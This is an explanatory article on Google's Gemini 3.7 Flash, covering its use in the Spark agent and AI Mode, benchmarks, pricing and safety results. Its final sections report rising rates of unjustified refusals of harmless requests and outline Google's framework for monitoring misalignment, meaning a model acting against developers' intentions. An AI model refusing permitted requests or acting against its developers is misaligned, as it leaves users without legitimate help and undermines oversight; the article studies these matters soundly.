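# Gemini 3.7 Flash in Gemini Spark and Google Search's AI Mode

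## Flash models, Gemini Spark and AI Mode before August 2026

On 13 August 2026 Google released the AI model Gemini 3.7 Flash and began using it in Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks for subscribers to two paid plans (Google, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*). The next day Google made the model an option for the same subscribers in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search (Search Engine Journal, *Google Brings Gemini 3.7 Flash To AI Mode In Search*). Spark was then almost three months old. AI Mode was a little over a year old and had more than a billion monthly users.

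A model here is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data and produces new text in response to what a user types. Gemini is Google's name for both its family of models and the chat app in which the public uses them. Models read and write in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Google charges outside developers per million tokens, with a higher price for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input).

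Google offers Gemini in several sizes. Flash models are smaller than Pro models, answer faster and cost less per token. Flash-Lite models are smaller and cheaper still. The number in the name marks the generation, so 3.5 Flash came before 3.6 Flash.

An agent is a model with tools and some freedom to use them. The software around the model lets it search the web, open a file or draft an email, then feeds back the result so the model can choose the next step, until the task is finished. Spark is Google's agent for personal and office chores. It runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working after the user closes the laptop. AI Mode mainly answers questions typed into Google Search. The user gets a written answer with links to web pages and can ask a follow-up. AI Mode is free, but through the summer of 2026 Spark required one of Google's paid AI subscriptions, Google AI Pro or Google AI Ultra.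 In the US, Pro cost $20 a month and Ultra between $100 and $200 depending on the usage limits, according to Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*.

### Why Google Search runs on Flash models

Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, gave the reasons in February 2026 in *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, an episode of the podcast Latent Space. Flash models are cheaper to run and have lower latency, meaning a shorter wait for the answer. Dean emphasized latency because people keep asking for longer outputs, which take more time since a model writes one token after another. His example was a programmer who used to ask for a single loop and now asks for a whole software package.

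Google has not published what an answer in AI Mode costs it, but its prices for outside developers give a rough idea of the cost gap between Pro and Flash models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card (a summary of a model's specifications and test results), lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50 and $9. At those prices, reading 10,000 tokens of web pages and writing a 1,000-token answer costs 3.2 cents on 3.1 Pro and 2.4 cents on 3.5 Flash. Flash is a quarter cheaper, which saves $8 million over a billion answers. The gap in Google's own costs may be wider or narrower. In *Gemini 3.5*, its release post for 3.5 Flash, Google claimed that the model writes four times as many tokens per second as other frontier models, which it did not name.

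To keep the answers good, Google relies on a training method called distillation. Engineers first train a large model, which assigns a probability to every token that might come next at each point in a text. They then train a smaller model to reproduce those probabilities, whereas ordinary training would show it only the token that actually came next. For example, after the words "the capital of Australia is", the text supplies only "Canberra", but the large model's probabilities also indicate that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "purple" is not. Dean said this extra information makes it useful to pass over the same training data many times, and that the small model can end up close to the large one.

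The method began with image models. Dean recalled that with a collection of about 300 million images, Google got better results from some 50 specialist models, such as one good at mammals and another at indoor scenes, than from one generalist. Running all 50 for every request was impractical, so researchers compressed them into one model. Today they usually compress a single very large model instead.

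Dean claimed that for several generations each new Flash model has matched or substantially outperformed the previous generation's Pro. The published scores mostly support this for 3.5 Flash. In the model card for 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash scores higher than 3.1 Pro on nine of the ten measures. The widest gap is in long software-engineering tasks, where 3.5 Flash scored 37% and 3.1 Pro 12%; on several others the lead is a point or two. 3.1 Pro leads only on a test with very long inputs (128,000 tokens), by 84.9% to 77.3%. Google chose which tests to publish, so the selection is favourable, though fairly broad.

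Alessio Fanelli, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that the expense of a large model becomes hard to justify if a cheap one can soon do nearly everything most people want. Dean replied that people's requests change. He had noticed in his own programming that he gave the models harder work as they improved. The small model also needs a large one to learn from, so Google cannot simply stop making large ones.

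A smaller model also particularly suits Search because AI Mode fetches web pages before it writes an answer, so the model can look up obscure facts. Search Engine Journal reported from the same interview that Dean thinks memorising such facts wastes a model's limited capacity. It concluded that Google expects, for generations to come, to develop new abilities in large models and deliver them to the public through Flash models.

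### AI Mode's models from November 2025 to July 2026

AI Mode first ran on Gemini 2.0. What users get depends mostly on the default model, which answers when they haven't chosen one. Google can also add a model to AI Mode as a menu option, a much smaller step than making it the default.

In November 2025, Google added Gemini 3 Pro to AI Mode on the day the model was released, as an option alongside the existing default. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Flash For Google AI Mode* (2025), published on 18 December, reported that Gemini 3 Flash was becoming the default worldwide. At the same time, Google opened 3 Pro to everyone in the US under the menu label "Thinking with 3 Pro", with higher usage limits for Pro and Ultra subscribers. Users could then choose the slower Pro model for hard questions and leave ordinary ones to Flash.

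On 19 May 2026, at I/O, its yearly conference for developers, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and made it the default in AI Mode for all users worldwide. Google wrote that day that it was already using 3.5 Pro internally and hoped to release it in June. On 21 July, 3.5 Pro was still in testing with partners, and on 13 August Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) noted that Google had yet to deliver it. The public therefore got the small model of the 3.5 series before the Pro model, the reverse of the order in the previous autumn. That need not contradict Dean's account, because he also said that Google keeps some large models for internal use and never releases them. Google has not disclosed which model, if any, served as the teacher for 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* gives only its starting point, Gemini 3 Flash.

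At the same conference, Google said in *A new era for AI Search* that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users. It also said the number of questions had more than doubled every quarter since the launch a year earlier, which means at least sixteenfold growth over four quarters. These are Google's own counts, and the company did not explain how much use makes someone a monthly user. By the same kind of count, the Gemini app had more than 900 million monthly users. 3.5 Flash became the default there too and also ran Spark, so all three products now used the same Flash model.

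AI Mode kept the same default model through July. Google released three more models on 21 July, but only 3.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest general-purpose one, went to Google Search. Google did not say which part of Search would use it.

### Gemini Spark's launch and the countries that got it

Google also presented Spark on 19 May. *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) gives examples of the agent's uses. Spark could check a user's credit-card statements every month for new or hidden subscription fees, collect the deadlines from a school's emails and send both parents a daily digest, or turn scattered meeting notes into a finished document with a covering email. Users choose whether to switch Spark on and which apps to connect to it, and Google designed it to ask before it spends money or sends an email.

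SiliconANGLE's *Google's new Gemini Spark is an always-on AI agent* (2026) reported that Spark ran at launch on 3.5 Flash and Antigravity, Google's software for running agents. Google called the model "Gemini 3.5" in its launch post for Spark and "3.5 Flash" in its release post for the model, published the same day. Both names referred to the same model in May, when no other general model in the 3.5 series was available, but they were no longer interchangeable by late July.

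Google first gave Spark to a small group of testers and planned to open it to Ultra subscribers in the US the following week. Das Gupta (2026) reported its arrival at the end of the month, and *Gemini Spark* (2026), a set of personal notes, dates it to 29 May. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists later changes by date. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) report the last step before August in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*.

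| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Selected testers | Not stated |
| 29 May | Ultra subscribers | United States |
| 17 June | Ultra subscribers | Wherever the Gemini app is available, except the UK, Switzerland, the European Economic Area, Nigeria, India, Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Australia and Canada |
| 14 July | Ultra subscribers | Wherever the Gemini app is available, except the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland and the UK |
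| 16 July | Pro subscribers | United States, in English |
| 30 July | Pro subscribers | "Over 160 additional countries" |

Google's entry for 17 June omits the required subscription. It must have been Ultra, because a month later Android Authority's *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you* (2026) still described Spark as open only to Ultra subscribers. The dates mark the start of each release, so some subscribers may have received the agent later. In Australia, for instance, Google expected the rollout to Pro subscribers to take a few weeks.

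For Americans, the main effect of the July step was a lower price. Google had introduced a $100-a-month version of Ultra on the day it announced Spark, and from the end of May that was the cheapest way to get the agent. From 16 July, the minimum was $20 a month. Free Gemini users still had no access. On 30 July, Google also announced that Spark could use the Chrome browser with a person's saved passwords, but subscribers outside the US did not get this at first.

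On 31 July, Google told Gemini app users in *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026) that Spark was "now available worldwide". A footnote excluded 33 countries: the UK, Switzerland, Nigeria and the members of the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Several of these are among the richest markets in the world. The Gemini app works in all 33, so the obstacle concerns the agent and not Google's models as such.

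Google has given no reason for the four exclusions, which it named in its list of changes and on its help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. The help page still listed them in the autumn. Belfiore (2026), in *Gemini Spark*, an article for the French site Clubic, looked for an explanation in Google's documentation in early August and found none. Belfiore compared the exclusions to Apple's decision in June to postpone its new Siri in the European Union over a dispute about the Digital Markets Act. As the European Commission applies that law, rival assistants should get access to a phone's functions comparable to Siri's. The comparison is a reasonable guess about the EU, though Google has not mentioned the Act in connection with Spark. It cannot explain the exclusion of the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria, where the Act does not apply.

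Subscribers in the excluded countries still pay for the same plans. The personal notes on Spark, written by someone who lives in Belgium, list Belgian prices of €21.99 a month for Pro and €99.99 or €219.99 for Ultra. The writer took these prices from a page that a software tool fetched and advises rechecking them.

### Gemini 3.6 Flash, and whether Spark used it

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, nine weeks after 3.5 Flash and three weeks before 3.7 Flash. It is a revision of 3.5 Flash aimed at developers whose agents were using too many tokens. An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and the developer pays for the tokens in every step. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, the new model needed 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash on a set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, and took fewer steps to finish a task.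 Google also cut the output price from $9 to $7.50 per million tokens and left the input price at $1.50. If a developer's tasks resemble the tests, the lower token use and lower price together reduce the cost of output by about 31% for the same work. The model also did somewhat better than 3.5 Flash at programming and office work.

The other two releases that day had narrower uses. Google built 3.5 Flash-Lite for high volumes of simple requests and priced it at $0.30 and $2.50 per million tokens. It trained 3.5 Flash Cyber to find and repair security flaws and offered it only to governments and trusted partners.

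Everyone with the Gemini app could pick 3.6 Flash from its model menu. Press accounts conflict on whether Spark also switched to it. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini Spark in India with Agentic capabilities across apps* (2026), published on 29 July, cited a Google blog post in reporting that 3.6 Flash powered the agent. Engadget's article on the opening to US Pro subscribers said Spark ran on Gemini 3.5. That opening began five days before 3.6 Flash was released, so Engadget may have described Spark as it was before the release.

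Google's own posts also conflict about which model Spark uses. In late July the company published nearly the same text, titled *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), for several countries. In the Malaysian version, Spark is "Driven by Gemini 3.6 Flash", but in the Australian version, dated 29 July, the same sentence has "Driven by Gemini 3.5".

Elsewhere Google left the matter open. It did not mention Spark when it released 3.6 Flash. That model's card lists "Gemini App" among the places where the model is available, which may or may not include Spark. Three weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) listed the more specific "Gemini App - Spark". The 21 July entry in Google's release notes, which Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, covers the model menu but does not mention Spark. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) reports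 the new model and the wider access to Spark as separate news items.

Spark probably moved to 3.6 Flash in the last ten days of July, at least in Malaysia and India, without any announcement from Google. Someone had to add the newer name to the Malaysian text deliberately, and the Indian post used it too. "Gemini 3.5" is the wording from the May launch, and an editor in Australia could easily have carried it over. Google may also have changed the model in some countries before others, in which case the conflicting posts were correct when published. Google compared 3.7 Flash with 3.6 Flash in its announcement, so the published comparison probably understates the change on 13 August for subscribers whose Spark was still running on 3.5 Flash.

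## 13 August 2026: Gemini 3.7 Flash and its tested abilities

Gemini 3.7 Flash is a revision of 3.6 Flash, which Google had released three weeks earlier. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and outputs only text. A request can contain up to 1,048,576 tokens, roughly 1,500 printed pages, and an answer up to 65,536. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives the same limits for 3.6 Flash.

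Before it answers, the model writes out intermediate steps of reasoning, which Google calls thinking. Developers can set the amount of thinking to low, medium (the default) or high. More thinking tends to improve answers to hard questions, but it takes longer, and developers pay for the thinking tokens as well as the answer. Google Cloud recommends high for work such as multi-step reasoning about videos over an hour long, and low for quick searches of a transcript.

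Google has disclosed little about how it made the model. Google DeepMind's model card credits "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation" without describing them. In its announcement, Google added only that it had listened to developers and would use the same innovations in future models. For the architecture, training data and hardware, the card refers readers to the card for 3.6 Flash, which in turn refers them to the card for 3.5 Flash. Google has not revealed the model's size. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from further training, how much from a larger unreleased model used as a teacher, and how much from longer thinking, which developers would have to pay for.

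### Programming tests

Google compared Gemini 3.7 Flash with its predecessor and with mid-range models from its main rivals, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic also sells the larger Opus and Fable models, while Terra sits between OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The table below shows the programming scores in the model card, with the Artificial Analysis index, a broader measure, in the last row.

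| Test | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Sonnet 5 | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 43.6% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 41.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.3% | 48.6% | 53.8% | 69.6% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 | 85.8% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| Terminal-bench 3.0 | 14.9% | 5.4% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| Code Arena (Elo score) | 1588 | 1538 | 1541 | 1523 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 56 | 52 | 55 | 57 |

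FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. It measures whether the people who maintain a software project would accept a model's change to it. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and marking schemes (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero, even if the program runs correctly. Other changes are scored on a weighted list of criteria, such as readable code and useful tests. The Main set contains the 100 hardest tasks.

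One published example shows how strict the marking is. The model had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the right text, but any later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed.

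A score of 43.6% is therefore an average mark, not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. That share must be at least 43.6%, because rejected changes earn zero and accepted ones earn at most 100%. When Cognition introduced the benchmark in June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the Main set, 34.3%. Cognition has since revised the test, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, was at least in the range of Opus 4.8's June score. Its lead over Sonnet 5 and Terra is too small to mean much. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the test also runs different models in different agent software, which can easily shift a score by a point or two.

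DeepSWE, made by the firm Datacurve, has longer tasks. According to Epoch AI, there are 113 tasks across 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The agent works without internet access, and a hidden program checks how the software behaves, regardless of how the agent wrote it. Each model attempts the full set four times, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed.

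On this test, 3.7 Flash made its largest percentage-point gain among the programming tests. Google's documents differ slightly on the size of the gain, with 3.6 Flash at 49.0% in the announcement and 48.6% in the new model card. The July card for 3.6 Flash lists 49%, so the announcement's figure is probably that rounded number with a decimal added. Google Cloud also gives the new model 63.7% instead of 65.3%, a difference of fewer than two of the 113 tasks. The improvement is about 15 points or more on any of these figures.

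Terra still leads 3.7 Flash on DeepSWE by four points. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model of that generation, also leads it. Google's July table for 3.6 Flash listed Luna with a score of 67% and a price of $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, but the August table leaves it out. A reader of the August table alone would wrongly conclude that only a much more expensive model beats 3.7 Flash at long programming tasks.

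Terminal-Bench measures how well an agent uses a command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, presents 89 tasks based on real work, each with its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests of the result. A later audit, *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, and version 2.1 fixes them.

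On version 2.1, the model card shows a gain of almost eight points, from 78.0% for 3.6 Flash to 85.8% for 3.7 Flash. Google Cloud's guide lists a much lower score for 3.6 Flash, 73.0%, which makes the gain twelve points. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a report by the outside firm Artificial Analysis, supports the smaller gain. The firm tested the new model before its release and also found an improvement of eight points.

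The comparison with rivals on this version is less certain. The team behind Terminal-Bench measured Terra at 78.4% and Sonnet 5 at 74.6%, well below the scores Google reports for them. 3.7 Flash would be ahead of Terra by the team's figures, but it is slightly behind by Google's. Scores depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the command line. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving an OpenAI model from one such program to another lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, far more than Terra's 1.6-point lead in Google's table, and that the gap closed when the agents got a larger budget for each task.

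Version 3.0 is far harder and separates the models better. It has 74 tasks in seven fields, some of them outside programming, and an agent may have to produce a formal proof, a musical score or a design for a mechanical part. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 14.9%, or about 11 tasks, compared with about four for 3.6 Flash. The strongest models solved far more, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 33.8%. Google's figures for Terra and Sonnet 5 on this version match those of the test's makers, so the comparison is more reliable than the one for 2.1.

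### What a 50-point Elo lead means

Code Arena, which Google's announcement calls WebDev Arena, has no fixed answers. People see two websites or apps that different models have built from the same request, and vote for the one they prefer. The site then computes an Elo score for each model. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If model A is *d* points ahead of model B, the expected share of votes for A, leaving ties aside, is

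1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

3.7 Flash has 1588 points and 3.6 Flash has 1538, so *d* is 50. Ten to the power of −0.125 is about 0.75, and 1 divided by 1.75 is 0.57, so people should prefer the new model's work in about 57% of comparisons. The improvement is real, but a person building a single website might not notice it. 3.7 Flash leads Terra by 65 points, so people should prefer its work to Terra's in about 59% of comparisons.

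Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken charge of Google DeepMind a week before the release, published a chart of the three months of progress since 3.5 Flash, which the Chinese technology site ifanr reproduced in *Gemini 3.7 Flash正式发布，谷歌真的急了* (2026). The chart starts from an Elo score of 1506 and shows a gain of 82 points, which predicts that the newer model would win 62% of votes against 3.5 Flash. On DeepSWE, the Flash series rose from 37.0% to 65.3% over the same period, a much bigger change. Voters look at a page and perhaps click through it, while DeepSWE checks whether complicated software does what it should.

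### General ability and speed

Google's table shows a similar pattern outside programming, where the new model beats 3.6 Flash on nearly every test and roughly matches Terra. Across all 20 results in the table, including programming, it improves on 3.6 Flash in 18. The other two are versions of a test on reading complex charts, where it scored less than a point lower. It beats Sonnet 5 on 16 of the 19 results they share and Terra on 10 of 19. Terra's wins include several measures of office work and computer use.

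Gemini 3.7 Flash's clearest strength is handling long inputs. In one test, the model has to reproduce a particular one of eight very similar items in a conversation of up to about 128,000 tokens. 3.7 Flash averaged 97.0%, against 93.5% for Terra and 81.5% for Sonnet 5. It also leads on questions about long videos, with 85.4% to Terra's 78.9%. On HLE-Verified, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, it scored 53.6%, 2.5 percentage points more than Terra. It was slightly ahead of Terra on bioinformatics problems that human experts could solve, but scored 43.5% to Terra's 49.4% on those that experts found difficult.

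Google chose the tests in this table, but Artificial Analysis runs the same nine benchmarks on every model and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. The benchmarks, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, include office tasks, customer service for a simulated bank, command-line work, scientific programming, graduate-level science questions, research-level physics, factual knowledge and questions about long documents. With high thinking, 3.7 Flash scored 56, up from 52 for 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which is unrelated to Gemini Spark, both scored 57. Most of the gain over 3.6 Flash came from tests in which the model acts as an agent, which is also where Google's table shows the largest improvements.

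The headline scores come from the highest thinking settings, which many developers will not use. Scores differ widely between settings, particularly for Terra.

| Model and thinking level | Index score | Tokens written per second | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | 56 | 279 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, medium | 53 | 281 | $0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, low | 51 | 265 | $0.16 |
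| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 57 | 104 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 41 | 89 | $0.10 |

The Flash model loses five points between its high and low thinking settings, while Terra loses 16 between its maximum and low settings. Terra is cheaper at its low setting, but considerably weaker. The $0.53 figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash, its fourth Flash model* (September 2026). The other costs come from the firm's August test and its comparison page.

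3.7 Flash stands out most for its speed. On the day of release, Artificial Analysis measured about 340 tokens per second. Its comparison page lists about 280, which is still nearly three times Terra's speed. The firm does not explain the change, but Google may have had more spare capacity on the first day. The time to finish a task is a more practical measure. With high thinking, 3.7 Flash takes an average of 1.7 minutes, which Artificial Analysis calls 40% faster than Terra at its maximum setting. This gain is smaller than the difference in tokens per second because 3.7 Flash writes more.

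*A Flash model just landed at #3* (2026), from the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, combined 65 public rankings into one and put 3.7 Flash third, level with Claude Opus 5 and one point behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Only five points separated the top four models, a negligible gap on an Elo scale, so this result is not clearly stronger support for Google than the Artificial Analysis index. The newsletter's list of first places also includes results of 97.0, 85.4 and 30.4 that are identical to numbers in Google's model card, so its ranking partly repeats what Google published.

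Artificial Analysis has since moved from version 4.1.1 of its index to version 5.0.2. Its Spanish-language page on the model now shows a score of 39, against a median of 27 for models in a similar price range. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so the fall from 56 does not mean that the model got worse.

### Price, and what a task costs

Google charges developers $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash until 31 December 2026. Both prices double on 1 January 2027, to $1.50 and $7.50. Google correctly advertised the introductory price as half the original cost of 3.6 Flash, but the model card shows that Google gave 3.6 Flash the same temporary discount, so a developer already using the older model would save nothing per token by switching. These prices do not affect what Spark subscribers pay.

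An agent might read 400,000 tokens of code and documents during a job and write 20,000. At the introductory price, the input would cost $0.30 and the output $0.075, about $0.38 in total. In January the same job will cost $0.75. It would cost $1.00 with Sonnet 5, which charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and $1.04 with Terra, which charges $2 and $12. Sonnet 5's price is also a temporary discount. At the regular $3 and $15 listed in Google DeepMind's July card, the job would cost $1.50.

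Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, which the comparison above ignores. If Terra used as many tokens as 3.7 Flash, its higher prices would bring the average cost of an index task to between $1.07 and $1.28, but it costs $0.53. Terra therefore seems to use about half as many tokens, and choosing 3.7 Flash saves about a quarter rather than the nearly two thirds in the example above.

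The saving is also due to end in January. If Google doubles its prices as planned and nothing else changes, an average index task on 3.7 Flash will then cost $0.80, about 50% more than on Terra, for a score one point lower. Developers would be paying extra for speed. At the medium setting, a task would cost $0.52, roughly the same as on Terra, but the score would be three points further down the index.

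Artificial Analysis found that 3.7 Flash cost 30% less per task than 3.6 Flash. The firm does not specify which price it used for 3.6 Flash, but it was probably the original one, because the firm sets the new discount against "standard pricing" that the two models share. If so, the halved price alone would have cut the cost per task by 50%. A fall of only 30% means that 3.7 Flash used about 40% more tokens per task, weighted by price. This fits Google's statement that the new model "thinks more diligently" and puts more effort into planning. Some of the improvement in the scores would then come from longer thinking, with the discount covering the extra cost. The higher token use would also be a step back from July, when Google promoted 3.6 Flash for using fewer tokens than 3.5 Flash.

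An agent that uses more tokens per attempt can still be cheaper if it fails less often. Google makes a similar argument, promising fewer retries and less human supervision. The DeepSWE scores partly support it. The old model's success rate was 48.6% and the new one's is 65.3%. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a developer who reruns every failed job until it works would need about 2.1 attempts on average with the old model and 1.5 with the new one. That would save about a quarter of the attempts, not quite enough to offset a 40% rise in tokens per attempt. But it would also save some of the developer's time, which usually costs more than the tokens.

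### The missing Pro model

Google released 3.7 Flash while it was under criticism over Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had hoped to release in June. In mid-July Bloomberg reported that 3.5 Pro's coding ability was one reason for the delay (Southern, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*). A Chinese summary of the Bloomberg article, 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), gives more detail. Ten current and former employees described frustration among engineers, researchers and managers. In late June Google had updated Gemini's training data, hoping for better code, but the results were disappointing. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 3.2% on the day of the report.

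The employees also blamed the number of people at Google who have a say before a model is released, and the need to fit each model into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. Hsiao (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing*, reported that investors and Google's own researchers were increasingly convinced that the company was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI in writing software. According to ifanr's August summary, Reuters also cited a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's leaders, and reported that coding had not received enough resources for a time.

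Test results from August support the critics on the main point. Google's table compares 3.7 Flash with its rivals' mid-range models, and it does well against those. It does worse against their largest models. On Terminal-bench 3.0, Sol and Fable 5 solved more than twice as many tasks. Google had no larger model that could compete with them. Its newest public Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 12% on DeepSWE, so a programmer who wanted the best Google model for long coding jobs would have picked a Flash model. Google Cloud's guide describes 3.7 Flash as having "near-Pro agentic capabilities", but it scored far higher than 3.1 Pro on DeepSWE.

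Google told Bloomberg that it was releasing a range of models quickly and keeping them cost-effective for customers. It similarly presented 3.7 Flash as a cheap "workhorse" on which companies can afford to run many agents. A business that calls a model millions of times a day may well care more about the price and speed of each call than about having the model that can solve the hardest tasks. Google is in the same position with Spark and AI Mode, since it pays for every answer itself. Frequent updates also let it improve these products without waiting for a large model. ifanr saw the three-week cycle as partly a way to cope with a bad situation, but also as closer to what Google needed than a new Pro model every few months.

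On the day of the release, Google declined to discuss what would happen to 3.5 Pro. It had already begun training Gemini 4 and was pleased with the early results. Axios thought Google might drop 3.5 Pro and make Gemini 4 Pro its next large release.

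## What Google's safety tests of the model found

The model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash reports two kinds of safety test. Content-safety checks measure everyday behaviour, including whether the model writes things that Google's policies forbid or refuses requests it should answer. Tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework check for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as helping someone prepare a biological attack. 3.7 Flash did about as well as 3.6 Flash on the content-safety checks. It reached none of the framework's danger levels, but reached Google's early-warning mark for two of them.

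### Everyday content safety

Google DeepMind used software to evaluate the model's replies in five tests. Three checked for breaches of Google's safety policies, one in replies to text, one across several languages, and one in replies to images. The fourth rated how objective the model's tone was when it refused a request. The fifth measured refusals of requests that sound harmful but aren't, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

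The card shows only the change from the previous model, in percentage points. The table also gives the corresponding figures from the card for 3.6 Flash and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for the model that followed in September.

| Check | Better score | 3.6 Flash against 3.5 | 3.7 Flash against 3.6 | 3.8 Flash against 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | Lower | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.4 |
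| Multilingual safety | Lower | −5.45 | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Image safety | Lower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone of refusals | Higher | −3.31 | −0.47 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 |

3.7 Flash did worse than 3.6 Flash on text safety, tone and unjustified refusals, better on multilingual safety, and the same on images. Google DeepMind concludes that the two models perform "similarly", which is fair, since the changes are small compared with the swings of more than five points in multilingual safety before and after this release. But the decline in text safety reversed most of the improvement from three weeks earlier. That comparison is rough, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns against comparing results across model cards.

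Unjustified refusals rose with all three models. One possible cause is that Google strengthened its safeguards against weapons and hacking requests in both July and August, and stricter safeguards tend to block more harmless questions. Google DeepMind wrote in July that it had also trained 3.6 Flash to refuse fewer legitimate requests, but the model's rate of unjustified refusals still rose slightly.

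The card omits the underlying failure rates, so it is hard to judge how much the decline in text safety matters. A rise of 1.17 points could take the failure rate from 1% to 2.17%, more than double, or from 20% to 21.17%, which few users would notice. The card also omits the number of test requests. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 5% of the time. With 1,000 requests per model, chance alone would often produce a gap of about one point. With 100,000 requests, the typical gap would be about a tenth of a point, and a rise of 1.17 points would almost certainly be real.

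Google says it expects these scores to vary and that its staff check the flagged replies by hand. They found that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". A false positive is a harmless reply that the software flagged by mistake, while a reply that is "not egregious" may still break the rules in a minor way. The card does not give the number in each group. If nearly all were false positives, the new model is no less safe than the old one, but if most were minor breaches, it is slightly less safe. "Overwhelmingly" also leaves room for a few serious cases. The cards for 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash contain the same sentence, so it reveals little about this model in particular, though Google may well repeat the review for every model.

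Google also used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The testers were not part of the team that developed the model, but according to the July card they belonged to Google's own Trust & Safety organisation. 3.7 Flash met the company's launch requirements for child safety, and the testers rated its overall content safety as similar to or better than that of 3.6 Flash. They also looked for problems that Google's policies do not cover, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for comparison, and found nothing egregious. These results are some evidence against a real decline in text safety, although the card gives no figures for them either.

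Because Google sells access to the model, outside researchers could send the same risky requests to 3.7 Flash and 3.6 Flash and compare the answers, which would probably reveal any large decline in safety. They would need Google's test requests and grading software to reproduce its figures, and the flagged replies to check its manual review.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google introduced the framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It assessed 3.7 Flash under version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. This version covers four areas:

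- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- AI research done by AI, together with misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions

The framework is based mainly on critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if Google added no safeguards. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities each would require. The April version added tracked capability levels, which are lower and cover significant but not severe harm. So far Google has defined these only for CBRN weapons and misalignment.

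Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level as a warning that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, Google estimates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves more safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, Google may raise the threshold instead.

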